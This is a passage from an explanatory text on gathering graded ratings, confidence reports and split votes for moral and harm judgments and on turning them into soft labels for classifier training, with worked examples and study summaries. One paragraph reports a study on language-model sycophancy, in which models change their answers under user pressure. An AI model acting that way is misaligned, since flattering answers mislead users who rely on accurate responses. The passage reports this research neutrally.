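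The model cannot correct for strictness that the whole group shares. Adding 1 to every θ and subtracting 1 from every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the average b, usually at zero. If everyone the developer hired is strict, the model's estimates for the acts will include that strictness.

Removing b makes sense for ranking acts by severity. But to predict how many people would call the father's act seriously wrong, the developer should keep b, predict each person's rating from θ + b, and count the predicted ratings that are at least that severe. To find out whether b reflects moral differences as well as different uses of the scale, the developer could also ask a question that doesn't involve a scale, such as which acts, if any, the father should apologise for. If Ben thinks the father should apologise for reading one message and Ana disagrees, at least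 some of the difference between them is moral.

### Ratings of harm in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected graded ratings to study requests that a label of "harmful" or "harmless" would misrepresent. They started with 5,692 requests to AI systems and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from level 0 (benign) to level 1 (unambiguously harmful). A search algorithm then selected 150 of these versions, 64% from levels 0.4 to 0.6.

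One hundred US adults rated all 150 prompts for potential harm from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate response. A question about the weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders was the example for 100. Raters placed everything else according to their own values.

The language model's levels predicted the human ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59. People disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

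Part of this pattern follows from the limits of the scale. An average near 0 or 100 is possible only if nearly everyone agrees. With an average of 5, for example, the standard deviation can't exceed about 22 points. With an average of 50, it can be anything from 0, if everyone chooses 50, to 50, if half choose 0 and half choose 100. Since the scale doesn't force people to disagree when the average is near the middle, the disagreement found there is a real finding about people.

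A binary label would lose little at the extremes. The researchers added three plainly harmful requests as a check, which averaged 92, and three plainly harmless ones, which averaged 7. In the middle, a binary label would hide both the intermediate ratings and the disagreement. It's unclear how much this matters for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose so many borderline prompts. They also didn't report asking how sure people were, so a 50 could mean moderate harm or doubt about whether there was any. Someone might also think that an answer would do some harm but that people have a right to it, so a harm rating doesn't show whether they think giving the answer is wrong.

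Li and colleagues' analysis shows that whether to remove differences in strictness between raters depends on the question. To find out which features of a prompt raised the ratings, they gave each rater a separate baseline, which works much like b. Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings. To find out which people gave higher ratings, they instead gave each prompt a baseline and kept the differences between raters. People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

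These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. The researchers standardised all the ratings together, which only changes the units. Standardising each rater's scores separately would have given every rater the same average and removed even these modest differences in strictness.

The result for education is also a reason for developers to care who abandons a survey. If sliders lead people with less education to quit, the people who remain may rate the same prompts as less harmful.

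### Middling ratings of all-or-nothing items

PluriHarms began with prompts chosen to be borderline, whereas Ying and colleagues drew 30 random items from each of their nine benchmarks. A binary label corresponds to 0 or 100 on the sliders, but a large share of the 2,685 responses fell in between.

In one item, a man often promoted his political views in public, and participants judged which of three responses was most likely to be ethical: trying to change his mind, beating him to death, or imprisoning everyone who shared his views. Almost everyone rated persuasion highest, which matches the official answer, but most gave it only 50 to 80 points. Ying and colleagues interpret this as hesitation about whether changing someone's political views is the ethical thing to do. The official label is right about the ranking, but a model trained on it could learn that there is nothing wrong with persuading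 the man.

The way the researchers counted agreement with a label can also hide gradations. For yes-or-no moral questions, they counted an answer as agreeing if it was on the same side of 50 as the label. If the label was "yes", a 51 and a 100 both counted as agreement, and a 49 counted as disagreement. Dolnicar and colleagues' findings about individual cut-offs suggest that some people who gave a 45 might have answered "yes" if offered only two options.

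Many of the middling ratings were given with high confidence, which suggests that people saw the matter as one of degree. The moral items are harder to interpret because confidence was often low. The wording of the scale may have added to the ambiguity. One item asked whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue on its course, and the slider ran from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". "Definitely" expresses certainty, so a person who leaned towards "yes" with some doubt could reasonably have answered 60. A slider from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong" would have left doubt to be recorded in the separate confidence rating.

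## Confidence ratings and split votes

Someone who thinks an act is mildly wrong and someone who is unsure whether it is wrong can give the same slider rating, so a developer may want to ask raters directly how confident they are. A confidence rating also gives a soft label from a single person, without needing split votes from a group.

### From one person's answer to a soft label

A developer can ask an annotator for a verdict and a confidence rating, for a split vote, or for a forecast of how other people would answer. Suppose an annotator leans towards thinking that the father's act was acceptable, but expects most people to disagree. The same annotator could honestly give all four of these answers:

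| Question | Answer | Soft label (acceptable/wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Which verdict is right, and what is the chance that you are right, from 50% to 100%? | Acceptable, 70% | 70/30 |
| Which verdict is right, and how confident are you, from 0 (guessing) to 100 (certain)? | Acceptable, 40 | 70/30 |
| Divide 100 points according to how likely each verdict is to be right. | 70 and 30 | 70/30 |
| Out of 100 people, how many would call the act acceptable? | 45 | 45/55 |

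The ratings in the second row need to be converted to probabilities. Someone guessing between two verdicts gives each a 50% chance, so a rating of 0 means 50/50, and a rating of c gives the chosen verdict a probability of (50 + c/2)%. On that scale, "70% confident" means 85/15. A developer who copied the 70 into the label unconverted would double the weight on the other verdict, from 15 to 30.

Even on the scale from 50% to 100%, an annotator who is 70% sure that an act was acceptable may assign the remaining 30% to the possibility that the question has no answer, rather than to the opposite verdict. People also use numbers differently, so one person's 70% may express the same doubt as another's 90%. A split vote without clear instructions is as ambiguous as a slider, because an ambivalent annotator may divide the points by the strength of the reasons on each side. The forecast avoids that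 ambiguity but measures something different.

### Probabilities from six people instead of votes from 51

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested whether a few people's probabilities could replace many people's votes. Their task was image recognition. They used small, low-resolution pictures from a standard dataset called CIFAR-10, in which every picture belongs to one of ten categories, such as truck, ship or frog. An earlier project had collected about 51 hard labels for each picture. Collins and colleagues took 1,000 of the pictures, mostly ones that had divided the earlier annotators, and recruited 248 people in the US, so that about six people judged each one. They asked for three things:

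1. the most probable category, with a probability from 0 to 100
2. the second most probable category, with its own probability, if the annotator wanted to give one
3. any categories that the picture definitely did not show.

The probabilities an annotator gave often added up to less than 100%. If an annotator gives 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", 10% is unassigned. One method spreads it evenly over the other eight categories, giving each 1.25%. The other spreads it only over the categories that the annotator didn't rule out in the last question. If the annotator has ruled out all six animals, only "airplane" and "ship" remain, and each gets 5%. When annotators assigned the full 100% but hadn't ruled out every other category, the researchers still set aside a small share for those that remained possible.

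The researchers then trained three kinds of neural network on about 7,000 pictures, 900 of which had the new labels. They tested the networks on 3,000 other pictures with votes from the earlier project. They measured a loss that is lower when a network gives more probability to the categories people chose. The loss was 1.37 with the averaged labels from six people and 1.33 with those from 51, a difference well within the margin of error. It was 2.03 with the dataset's official hard labels. When the networks were instead trained on one randomly chosen person's label at a time, the losses were 1.28 with six people and 1.29 with 51.

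Asking fewer people more detailed questions took more time in total. The detailed questions took a median of 32 seconds per picture, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a hard label, so six people spent about 192 seconds on a picture, roughly twice the 92 seconds that 51 people needed. Collins and colleagues accept that their method has no clear advantage when total time matters most. It makes more sense when suitable annotators are scarce, as they are in medicine. Its advantage was largest when the networks were trained on answers from only one or two people per picture.

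It's less clear how much the exact probabilities contributed. When the researchers kept just each annotator's two most probable categories and weighted them equally, the loss rose only from 1.28 to 1.30, again within the margin of error. Even labels that gave equal weight to all ten categories, and so contained no information about the picture, produced a lower loss (1.60) than the official hard labels. Much of the improvement over hard labels may therefore come from discouraging overconfident predictions on difficult pictures.

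For a moral question with two possible verdicts, an annotator gives only a choice and one number, which should take less than 32 seconds on top of the reading. But the annotators who labeled the pictures were trying to find a correct answer, and they put it first 84% of the time, a check that nobody can run on verdicts about the father.

Collins and colleagues also asked annotators to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, because earlier research suggested that this makes answers more representative. The request is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce a crowd's labels, but a rating of 70% may then combine the annotator's own belief with a forecast of other people's answers. The two will usually be close for a picture of a truck. In the father's case, however, someone who is 95% sure that he was wrong may expect only 30 people in 100 to agree, and no number between 30% and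 95% would be a sensible answer.

### Forecasting the crowd

In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) asked 1,960 online workers to label photographs of ambiguous facial expressions on a five-level scale from negative to positive emotion. Each worker used one of four formats: picking one label, ticking every plausible label, ranking the plausible labels, or dividing 100 tokens between the labels. Half of the workers gave their own view, while the rest estimated what 100 other workers would choose. The researchers measured how closely the answers matched the distribution of single labels chosen by a separate group of 50 workers.

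The best results came from workers who ticked every label they thought others would choose. Six of these answers matched the crowd better than ten ordinary single choices and took 21.4% less time in total. When workers ticked labels from their own point of view, it took eight answers to beat the ten single choices, and those eight took only 3.2% less time. The researchers had expected dividing tokens, the most detailed format, to be the most accurate.

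The tokens predicted votes poorly because workers concentrated them on a few labels, whether or not the expression was clear. Asking for a forecast didn't correct this. Chung and colleagues compared the tokens with other people's votes, so the tokens may still have reflected what workers thought about their own answers. If all ten members of group A give "acceptable" 60 points, they can report their doubt accurately and still fail to predict their own 10–0 vote.

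The winning format adds little when a question has only two verdicts, because ticking both "acceptable" and "wrong" can only produce a 50/50 label. It could help when there are more options, such as a compromise or "neither is acceptable".

Chung and colleagues also limit their advice to cases where people disagree mainly because the material is ambiguous. They warn that forecasts may fail when annotators have strong personal biases, as in judging the ideology of a political speech. Many moral questions provoke similar biases. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so annotators who all condemn the father will probably forecast too much condemnation. A few forecasts can't replace a varied sample of people, though they can show how each annotator expects others to judge.

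### "Unsure" instead of a number

Some researchers doubt that annotators can express their uncertainty in numbers. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) avoided numerical ratings for this reason in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They showed 480 people images of digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images were handwritten, and others came from a neural network that blends two digits into one ambiguous shape. About six people judged each image.

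To make a soft label, the researchers counted a "yes" as 1 and an "unsure" as either 0.5 or 1, then rescaled each person's weights so they added up to 100%. Someone who says yes to 7 and is unsure about 1 produces a label of 67/33 if "unsure" counts as 0.5, and 50/50 if it counts as 1. The researchers averaged these labels across annotators.

New annotations can improve a model just by correcting wrong labels, so Pavlovic and colleagues also trained networks on the new majority labels to isolate the effect of softness. On images where annotators had disagreed, networks trained on soft labels with "unsure" counted as 0.5 were more accurate than those trained on majority labels, by 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points for handwritten digits and 4.4 to 6.3 points for blended ones. The larger benefit was in calibration, which here means how closely a network's probabilities match the spread of people's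 answers. Soft labels reduced the mismatch on these images by a third to three fifths. Counting "unsure" as 1 instead of 0.5 made little difference, so the exact weight probably doesn't matter much.

The experiment doesn't show how much the "unsure" option contributed, because the soft labels reflected both individual doubt and disagreement between annotators, and the researchers didn't compare them with soft labels made from yes-or-no answers. They also caution against assuming similar results for language tasks, and note that their method ignores differences in how readily people say "unsure".

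Collins and colleagues defend numerical confidence ratings, arguing that people can report their uncertainty reliably if researchers ask carefully, and that forcing people to choose a hard label makes the problem worse. The evidence that Pavlovic and colleagues cite against numerical ratings is weaker for moral verdicts, because it shows pronounced overconfidence when people have to produce numerical ranges but little general overconfidence on questions with two choices.

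The format would be easy to adapt to the father's case. An annotator could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the act was acceptable, and again when asked whether it was wrong. The developer should keep both answers as well as the label, because different pairs of answers can produce the same 50/50 label. Two answers of "unsure" express doubt, while two answers of "yes" may come from someone who thinks the father acted badly but within his rights.

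### Rewarding honest probabilities

Even people who know how sure they are may not bother to report it accurately, especially if they are paid the same whatever number they give. Economists and statisticians solve this problem for factual questions with proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe.

Suppose the question is whether an adult stranger had been writing to the father's daughter, and the police later find out. An annotator thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is yes. The outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the annotator loses the squared difference between the outcome and the reported probability r. The expected loss is:

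0.6 × (1 − r)² + 0.4 × r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.6)²

The last term is zero only when r = 0.6, so the honest answer is best. If the annotator's penalty is instead the absolute difference between the outcome and the report, the expected loss is 0.6 × (1 − r) + 0.4 × r = 0.6 − 0.2r, which falls as r rises.

| Reported probability | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
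| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the absolute-error rule, an annotator who is 60% sure does best by claiming to be certain, so a developer who used it would reward annotators for hiding their doubt. The squared-error rule, also known as the Brier score, gives annotators little reason to think harder, because someone who is 60% sure adds only 0.01 to their expected penalty by reporting 50%.

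Both calculations need an outcome, and no event will reveal whether the father acted wrongly. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) explains that researchers developed proper scoring rules for cases where whoever pays for the forecast will eventually learn the truth, such as whether a stock index rises next week.

If a developer scores an annotator's confidence against other annotators' verdicts, the annotator does best by forecasting those verdicts. Suppose an annotator is 95% sure that the father was wrong but expects 30% of others to agree. Under the squared-error rule, the best answer when scored against a randomly chosen annotator's verdict is 30%, and the developer would record that forecast as a moral belief. It is better to ask for the forecast openly, because the other annotators' actual answers provide a fair way to score it.

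### Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. The method gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Let x be the actual share of people who give an answer, and let g be the group's average prediction of that share. (The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the n predictions together and takes the nth root.) Let p be one person's own prediction. If that person gives answer k, the score is:

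ln(x_k / g_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

The first part is positive when answer k is surprisingly common and negative when it is surprisingly rare. The second part adds up the errors in the person's predictions for all the answers. It is zero if the predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The number α sets how much the predictions count.

Suppose 100 people judge the father, and all of them predict that 30% will say "wrong" and 70% "acceptable". In fact, 40 say "wrong" and 60 say "acceptable". With α = 1, the scores are:

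| Answer | Surprise | Prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Acceptable | ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

The minority does better because its view was more common than people expected. Nobody knows in advance which answer will be surprisingly common, but in theory the best guess is one's own opinion. A person who thinks the father was wrong knows that at least one person holds that view. This gives them a reason that others lack for believing the view is common, so they should expect the group to underestimate it. According to Prelec, people do better by answering honestly even when they believe they are in the minority.

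*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the strong assumptions this argument depends on. The group must be large, and everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, so that their predictions differ only because of their own opinions. The second assumption is doubtful for moral questions, since someone from a strict religious community and someone from a liberal city may predict very different verdicts on the father even if they agree about him.

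Dishonest patterns of behaviour can also be stable, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that some score at least as well as honesty. For example, if everyone swapped "acceptable" and "wrong" in both their answers and their predictions, all the scores would stay the same.

The method's main limitation for a developer interested in doubt is that it works only with a fixed set of answers. It rewards people for honestly answering "acceptable", but not for honestly reporting 60% confidence instead of 90%. A developer could turn confidence levels into separate answers, such as "acceptable, sure" and "acceptable, unsure", but people would then have to predict how common each one is.

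The evidence from real surveys is mixed, and two large preregistered studies were discouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 706 people in the UK about seven topics, including whether torture is morally permissible. One group read that an algorithm would score the truthfulness of their answers and that the top third would earn a bonus. This group's answers did not differ significantly from those of people paid only a flat fee, although one item missed the strict significance threshold of 0.007 by six millionths. An earlier study with the same questions had found differences on four of them.

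Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, gave 877 people ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the truth serum to make people more willing to admit agreement, but agreement averaged about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25 in the group with ordinary pay. Participants who knew their honesty would be scored may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Neville and Williams also consider whether they misjudged which answers people find embarrassing, in which case the lower scores could be more honest.

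*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of surveys about hypothetical choices, is more favourable to the truth serum. It describes evidence that the truth serum works better than asking people to swear an oath to be honest.

The results may be weak partly because survey participants usually don't learn how the scoring works, so they respond only to a promise that honesty will be rewarded. A model in training responds to the scores themselves. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They sampled groups of responses from a language model, each with an answer and a prediction of the group's answers, and used the truth-serum score as the reward. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from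 a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Those were factual questions, so the researchers could check the answers. On a moral question, the same reward might make a model stick to its verdict without improving it.

Asking people for forecasts can also affect their verdicts. Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak evidence of this when people made predictions alongside their own answers. On one of the seven topics, those answers differed significantly from those of a flat-fee group, which had answered all seven questions before predicting anything. Developers who want both verdicts and forecasts should collect all the verdicts first.

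### Confidence, consistency and conviction

On a factual question, researchers can check a confidence rating against the truth. If an annotator labels pictures with 70% confidence, about 70% of those labels should be correct. For moral verdicts, the closest substitute is to check consistency, since people who are unsure should change their answers more often than people who are sure.

Consistency is an imperfect test, though. An annotator who is only 70% sure that the father's act was acceptable may still give that verdict every time, because it always seems more likely to be right.

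A high rating may also express conviction, meaning how much the issue matters to someone and how firmly they intend to stand by their position. An annotator whose parents read her diary may say she is 100% sure because anything less would feel like betraying her younger self. She will probably give the same verdict every time, so a developer can't tell from her consistency whether her rating comes from weighing the case or from how much she cares about it. Low ratings are more informative because a developer can check whether those verdicts change more often.

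The evidence on moral questions is suggestive at best. The study of Florida voters suggests that certainty is related to stability. In the kidney studies, people changed their answers more often on close calls, as one would expect if doubt causes inconsistency, but the researchers judged closeness from people's choices, not from confidence ratings. Confidence was fairly repeatable with pictures. When Collins and colleagues showed people the same picture twice, only about 7% changed their most probable category, and the rest changed its probability by an average of 6%. But both showings were in the same batch of 27 pictures, so some people may have remembered their answers.

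A developer can test the confidence ratings by repeating some scenarios a few weeks later and separately asking annotators how much each issue matters to them. If low ratings predict changed verdicts even among issues that matter equally to annotators, the ratings contain information about doubt. If the ratings mostly follow how much an issue matters, they are closer to a measure of conviction.

Splitting votes by confidence can change which verdict a model learns. Suppose six annotators are 60% sure that the father's act was acceptable and four are certain that it was wrong. In a simple vote, "acceptable" wins 60 to 40. If each annotator's vote is split according to their confidence, "acceptable" averages only (6 × 60 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 36 points, so "wrong" wins 64 to 36. This is an improvement if the four noticed something the others missed, but if they only feel more strongly, the developer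 has let strength of feeling decide the label.

### Point budgets and quadratic voting

Sometimes a developer wants to know how strongly people feel, for example to find out which of several rules for a model matter most to them. A split vote can't show this, because everyone gets 100 points for each question, including questions they don't care about. A point budget instead gives each person a fixed number of points to divide among several questions.

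An ordinary budget of votes encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose an annotator cares about privacy with a strength of 3 and about children's safety with a strength of 4, and has 100 points to divide between the two. If each point counts as one vote and every vote has the same influence, the annotator does best by putting all 100 points on safety, which makes it look as if privacy doesn't matter at all.

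In quadratic voting, casting v votes on a question uses v² points, so one vote takes 1 point, two take 4, and three take 9. Each additional vote takes more points than the one before, which gives people a reason to spread their votes. With 100 points, the annotator's best choice is now six votes on privacy and eight on safety (36 + 64 = 100), which is the same ratio as the strengths of 3 and 4. Multiplying votes by strength gives a value of 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, whereas ten votes on safety alone would give only 40. Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration much as the squared-error score does, and the ordinary budget fails for much the same reason as the absolute-error score.

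The calculation assumes that people understand the prices and care about the result. Paid annotators may have little reason to care, because they earn the same whichever rule wins. Chung and colleagues' workers also piled up tokens in a simpler task, where they weren't rewarded for doing so.

Quadratic voting is also a poor way to record doubt about one case. An annotator who buys no votes on the father may be torn, indifferent or saving points for something else. The number of votes also depends on what else is in the batch. Two annotators may have the same opinion of what the father did, but one who judges him alongside nine trivial cases can spend many points on him, while one who judges him alongside nine murders will probably spend almost none.

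## From answers to soft labels and trained classifiers

After collecting answers, a developer combines them into labels and trains a classifier, a model that gives a probability to each possible answer. Groups A and B both average 60/40 in their split votes on the father, and a short formula gives how much of each group's spread is doubt and how much is disagreement.

### Doubt and disagreement in one formula

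Let p_i be the share of the vote that person i gives to "acceptable", from 0 to 1, and let m be the average of these shares. Then:

m(1 − m) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The left side is the total spread of the label. It is 0.25 for a 50/50 label and zero when everyone gives all their points to the same answer. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) measures doubt within people, and is zero if each person is certain. The variance measures disagreement between people, and is zero if they all split their points the same way.

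The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is m minus the average of p_i², and the variance of the p_i is the average of p_i² minus m². Adding the two cancels the average of p_i² and leaves m − m².

| Group | Votes for "acceptable" | Doubt within people | Disagreement between people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten of 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | six of 1, four of 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | five of 0.8, five of 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

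Group C, where everyone has some doubt and people also disagree, is probably closer to real life. The total is the same for all three groups because it depends only on m, so nobody can work out the other two columns from a stored label of 60/40. The developer should save every individual answer, with the date and an anonymous code for the person, and calculate labels from those records.

If each person gives only one yes or no, every p_i is 0 or 1, so the formula counts all the variance as disagreement between people, even if some were close to guessing. Repeated answers can supply the missing information. In the kidney studies, the same formula attributed about 39% of the variance to individuals changing their answers. But someone who is 60% sure may still say "acceptable" every time, which gives a p_i of 1 instead of 0.6.

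### How many people to ask

A label made from yes-or-no answers is the result of a small opinion poll. If 60% of a population would call the father's act acceptable, the share who say so in a random sample of n people will typically differ from 60% by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), the standard error.

| Voters | Standard error | Chance that most of them say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 6% |
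| 100 | 0.05 | 2% |

With five voters, the majority label is "wrong" almost a third of the time, even though most of the population disagrees. Halving the standard error requires four times as many voters.

Split votes can reduce the number of people needed because their standard error, √(variance of p_i / n), excludes the doubt within each person. For a population like group C, the standard error is 0.09 with five split votes and 0.22 with five yes-or-no answers. If everyone reported the side they leaned towards, the yes-or-no answers would also average 50% instead of 60%. For a population like group B, split votes don't reduce the number of people needed, because all the spread is between people. Any reduction also depends on people reporting their doubt accurately.

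Training labels can be noisier than test labels. A classifier learns from many similar scenarios, so random errors in their labels partly cancel out, but a test that compares the model with people on one scenario needs a good estimate for that scenario.

Smoothing helps with very small samples. If three people all call the act acceptable, a label of 100/0 is more extreme than three votes can justify. The developer can add one imaginary vote for each answer, which turns 3–0 into 4–1, or 80/20. These two added votes hardly change a large sample, since 50–0 becomes 51–1, or 98/2. In general, if k of n people say "acceptable", the smoothed share is (k + a)/(n + a + b), where a and b are the imaginary votes for "acceptable" and "wrong".

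The developer can estimate a and b from the whole dataset. *Scruples* fitted a Dirichlet distribution, the equivalent for its five possible verdicts, to estimate the best score any model could reach. A developer could also use the same distribution to smooth labels. But smoothing pulls every small sample towards the dataset's average, including those from scenarios that really are unusual.

### Matching the label to a population

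Adding annotators doesn't help if they don't represent the target population. Suppose 80% of parents and 40% of other adults would call the father's act acceptable, and the developer wants a label for a population that is half parents. The right label is 60/40. If only a third of the annotators are parents, the label will be about 53/47, however many annotators there are.

Survey researchers correct for this by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here parents get 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 and other adults get 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. Since parents should count twice as much as other adults, the developer can include each parent's answer twice.

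Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of copying on 3,000 tweets in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They started with real judgments of whether each tweet was offensive, then simulated strict and lenient annotators by raising or lowering the chance of an "offensive" judgment by 5 to 30 percentage points. The simulated population was half strict and half lenient, but the unbalanced datasets had too many lenient annotators. Classifiers trained on those datasets gave probabilities further from the true shares of "offensive" judgments, and the error grew with the gap between the two types. Copying the strict annotators' answers reduced the error to about that of a balanced dataset.

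The classifiers' F1 scores, which measure how well yes-or-no predictions avoid both missed cases and false alarms, hardly changed. A developer who checked only those predictions would not have noticed the unbalanced sample. On hate speech, which was rarer in the data, copying gave no clear benefit except on difficult tweets.

Giving an answer a weight of 2 counts it twice but doesn't add a participant. Nine answers, six with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2, are therefore about as precise as eight equally weighted answers (12² / 18). Weighting also works only for characteristics that the developer has recorded, and it assumes that the parents in the sample resemble parents in general. The developer still has to decide which population the label should represent. Teenagers might judge the father quite differently from adults, and whether to include them is a choice the developer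 can't settle with a formula.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

Some dissenting votes are mistakes, and a soft label gives them weight too. One way to find them is to show people their own answers later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

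The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, which means that much of the disagreement was real. Checking took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first round.

Someone who rejects their earlier answer to a moral question may have changed their mind after reading other people's reasons, so the developer should ask whether the earlier answer was a slip. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried letting the other annotators decide which explanations were valid, which left only 1.28 labels per pair. Doing this for moral verdicts would be a mistake because it would let the majority delete the minority's view.

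Automatic filters carry the same risk. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) studies texts that annotators had labeled for moral values such as care and loyalty. Removing the texts that annotators disagreed on most made the majority label easier to predict for tweets and slightly easier for Reddit posts, but not for news articles. The researchers removed these texts before creating the test set, so the test became easier too.

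One of Mokhberian and colleagues' examples of high disagreement was a tweet celebrating the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray. Its labels depended on whether annotators supported the police, so removing it would discard a real moral dispute. They themselves urge dataset builders to publish individual judgments. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that filtering out spam can also distort the label distribution.

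Whether disagreement seems to come from the material or from the annotators depends partly on what counts as an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* analysed the sentence pairs using two definitions. When an error meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more between sentence pairs (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When an error meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between sentence pairs (0.05). The estimates of variation between annotators are rough because there were only four.

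The same paper proposes a more direct test, in which annotators explain their answers and judge each other's. One shared truth is plausible if whether they accept an answer depends mainly on the item, but there are probably several coherent points of view if it depends mainly on who is judging whom. In the father's case, parents might consistently accept other parents' explanations and reject those of people without children. A developer who found that pattern should keep the groups' answers separate.

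### Training on a soft label

To train a classifier on a soft label, developers usually use cross-entropy, a formula that compares the label's weights p_k with the model's probabilities q_k:

loss = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

For a 60/40 label, the cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), where q is the model's probability of "acceptable". The majority label puts all its weight on "acceptable", so its loss is −ln q.

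| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 1.85 | 0.01 |

Training lowers the loss, so the soft label pulls the model towards 60% and the majority label pulls it towards certainty. For any label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* explains that the loss is a fixed amount that depends only on the label, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the label and positive otherwise. The squared-error score for annotators has the same property.

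The loss on a divided case therefore can't reach zero. For the father's case, it is at least 0.67 even for a perfect model. The table also suggests that soft labels mainly prevent overconfidence, since moving the prediction from 60% to 50% hardly changes the loss, while moving it from 60% to 99% nearly triples it.

Developers can get the same result without soft labels by including each vote as a separate training example. If the father's case appears ten times, labeled "acceptable" six times and "wrong" four times, the total loss is −6 ln q − 4 ln(1 − q). This is exactly ten times the loss for the soft label, so the best q is still 60%. The advantage over the majority label therefore comes from keeping the four dissenting votes, not from writing the label as a fraction. The factor of ten matters only when some scenarios have more votes than others. A scenario with 1,000 votes then influences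 the model 100 times as much as one with ten, unless the developer divides each scenario's loss by its number of votes.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, proved a similar result for a method that randomly draws one vote per item on each pass through the training data. On average, its loss is the same as with the soft label. They tested it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with about 50 votes each, training on 80% of the pictures and measuring the loss against the votes on the rest. The loss was 0.505 with random draws, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels.

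They also tried label smoothing, which moves a little weight from each picture's top answer to the others, regardless of how much people disagreed. The resulting model's loss was 0.626, better than with majority labels, but its uncertainty matched people's disagreement less well (a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.29 for majority labels and 0.39 for soft labels). When the researchers instead gave each picture another picture's votes, accuracy fell from 87% to 12%. Adding the same uncertainty to every picture is better than adding none, but most of the benefit comes from being uncertain about the pictures people disagree on.

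With only 5 to 50 votes per picture, training on individual votes did slightly better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons, though none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The votes had to be redrawn during training, and when the same randomly drawn vote was kept for 50 passes through the data, the loss rose to 0.669. Unless a confidence rating or a split vote softens the label, datasets with one annotator per scenario have a similar problem, because the same vote is used throughout training.

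*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive comparison in which soft labels and separate training examples for each vote both outperformed more complex approaches, so the added complexity may not be worth the trouble.

### What the votes added in *Scruples*

*Scruples* was an early test of these methods on moral verdicts. Its 626,714 judgments come from a forum where readers said who was in the wrong: the post's author (30% of judgments), someone else (54%), everybody (5%) or nobody (9%). The rest asked for more information. The researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on majority labels, soft labels and individual votes. They adjusted each model's overall confidence before comparing them, so that soft labels wouldn't score better just by making predictions less confident.

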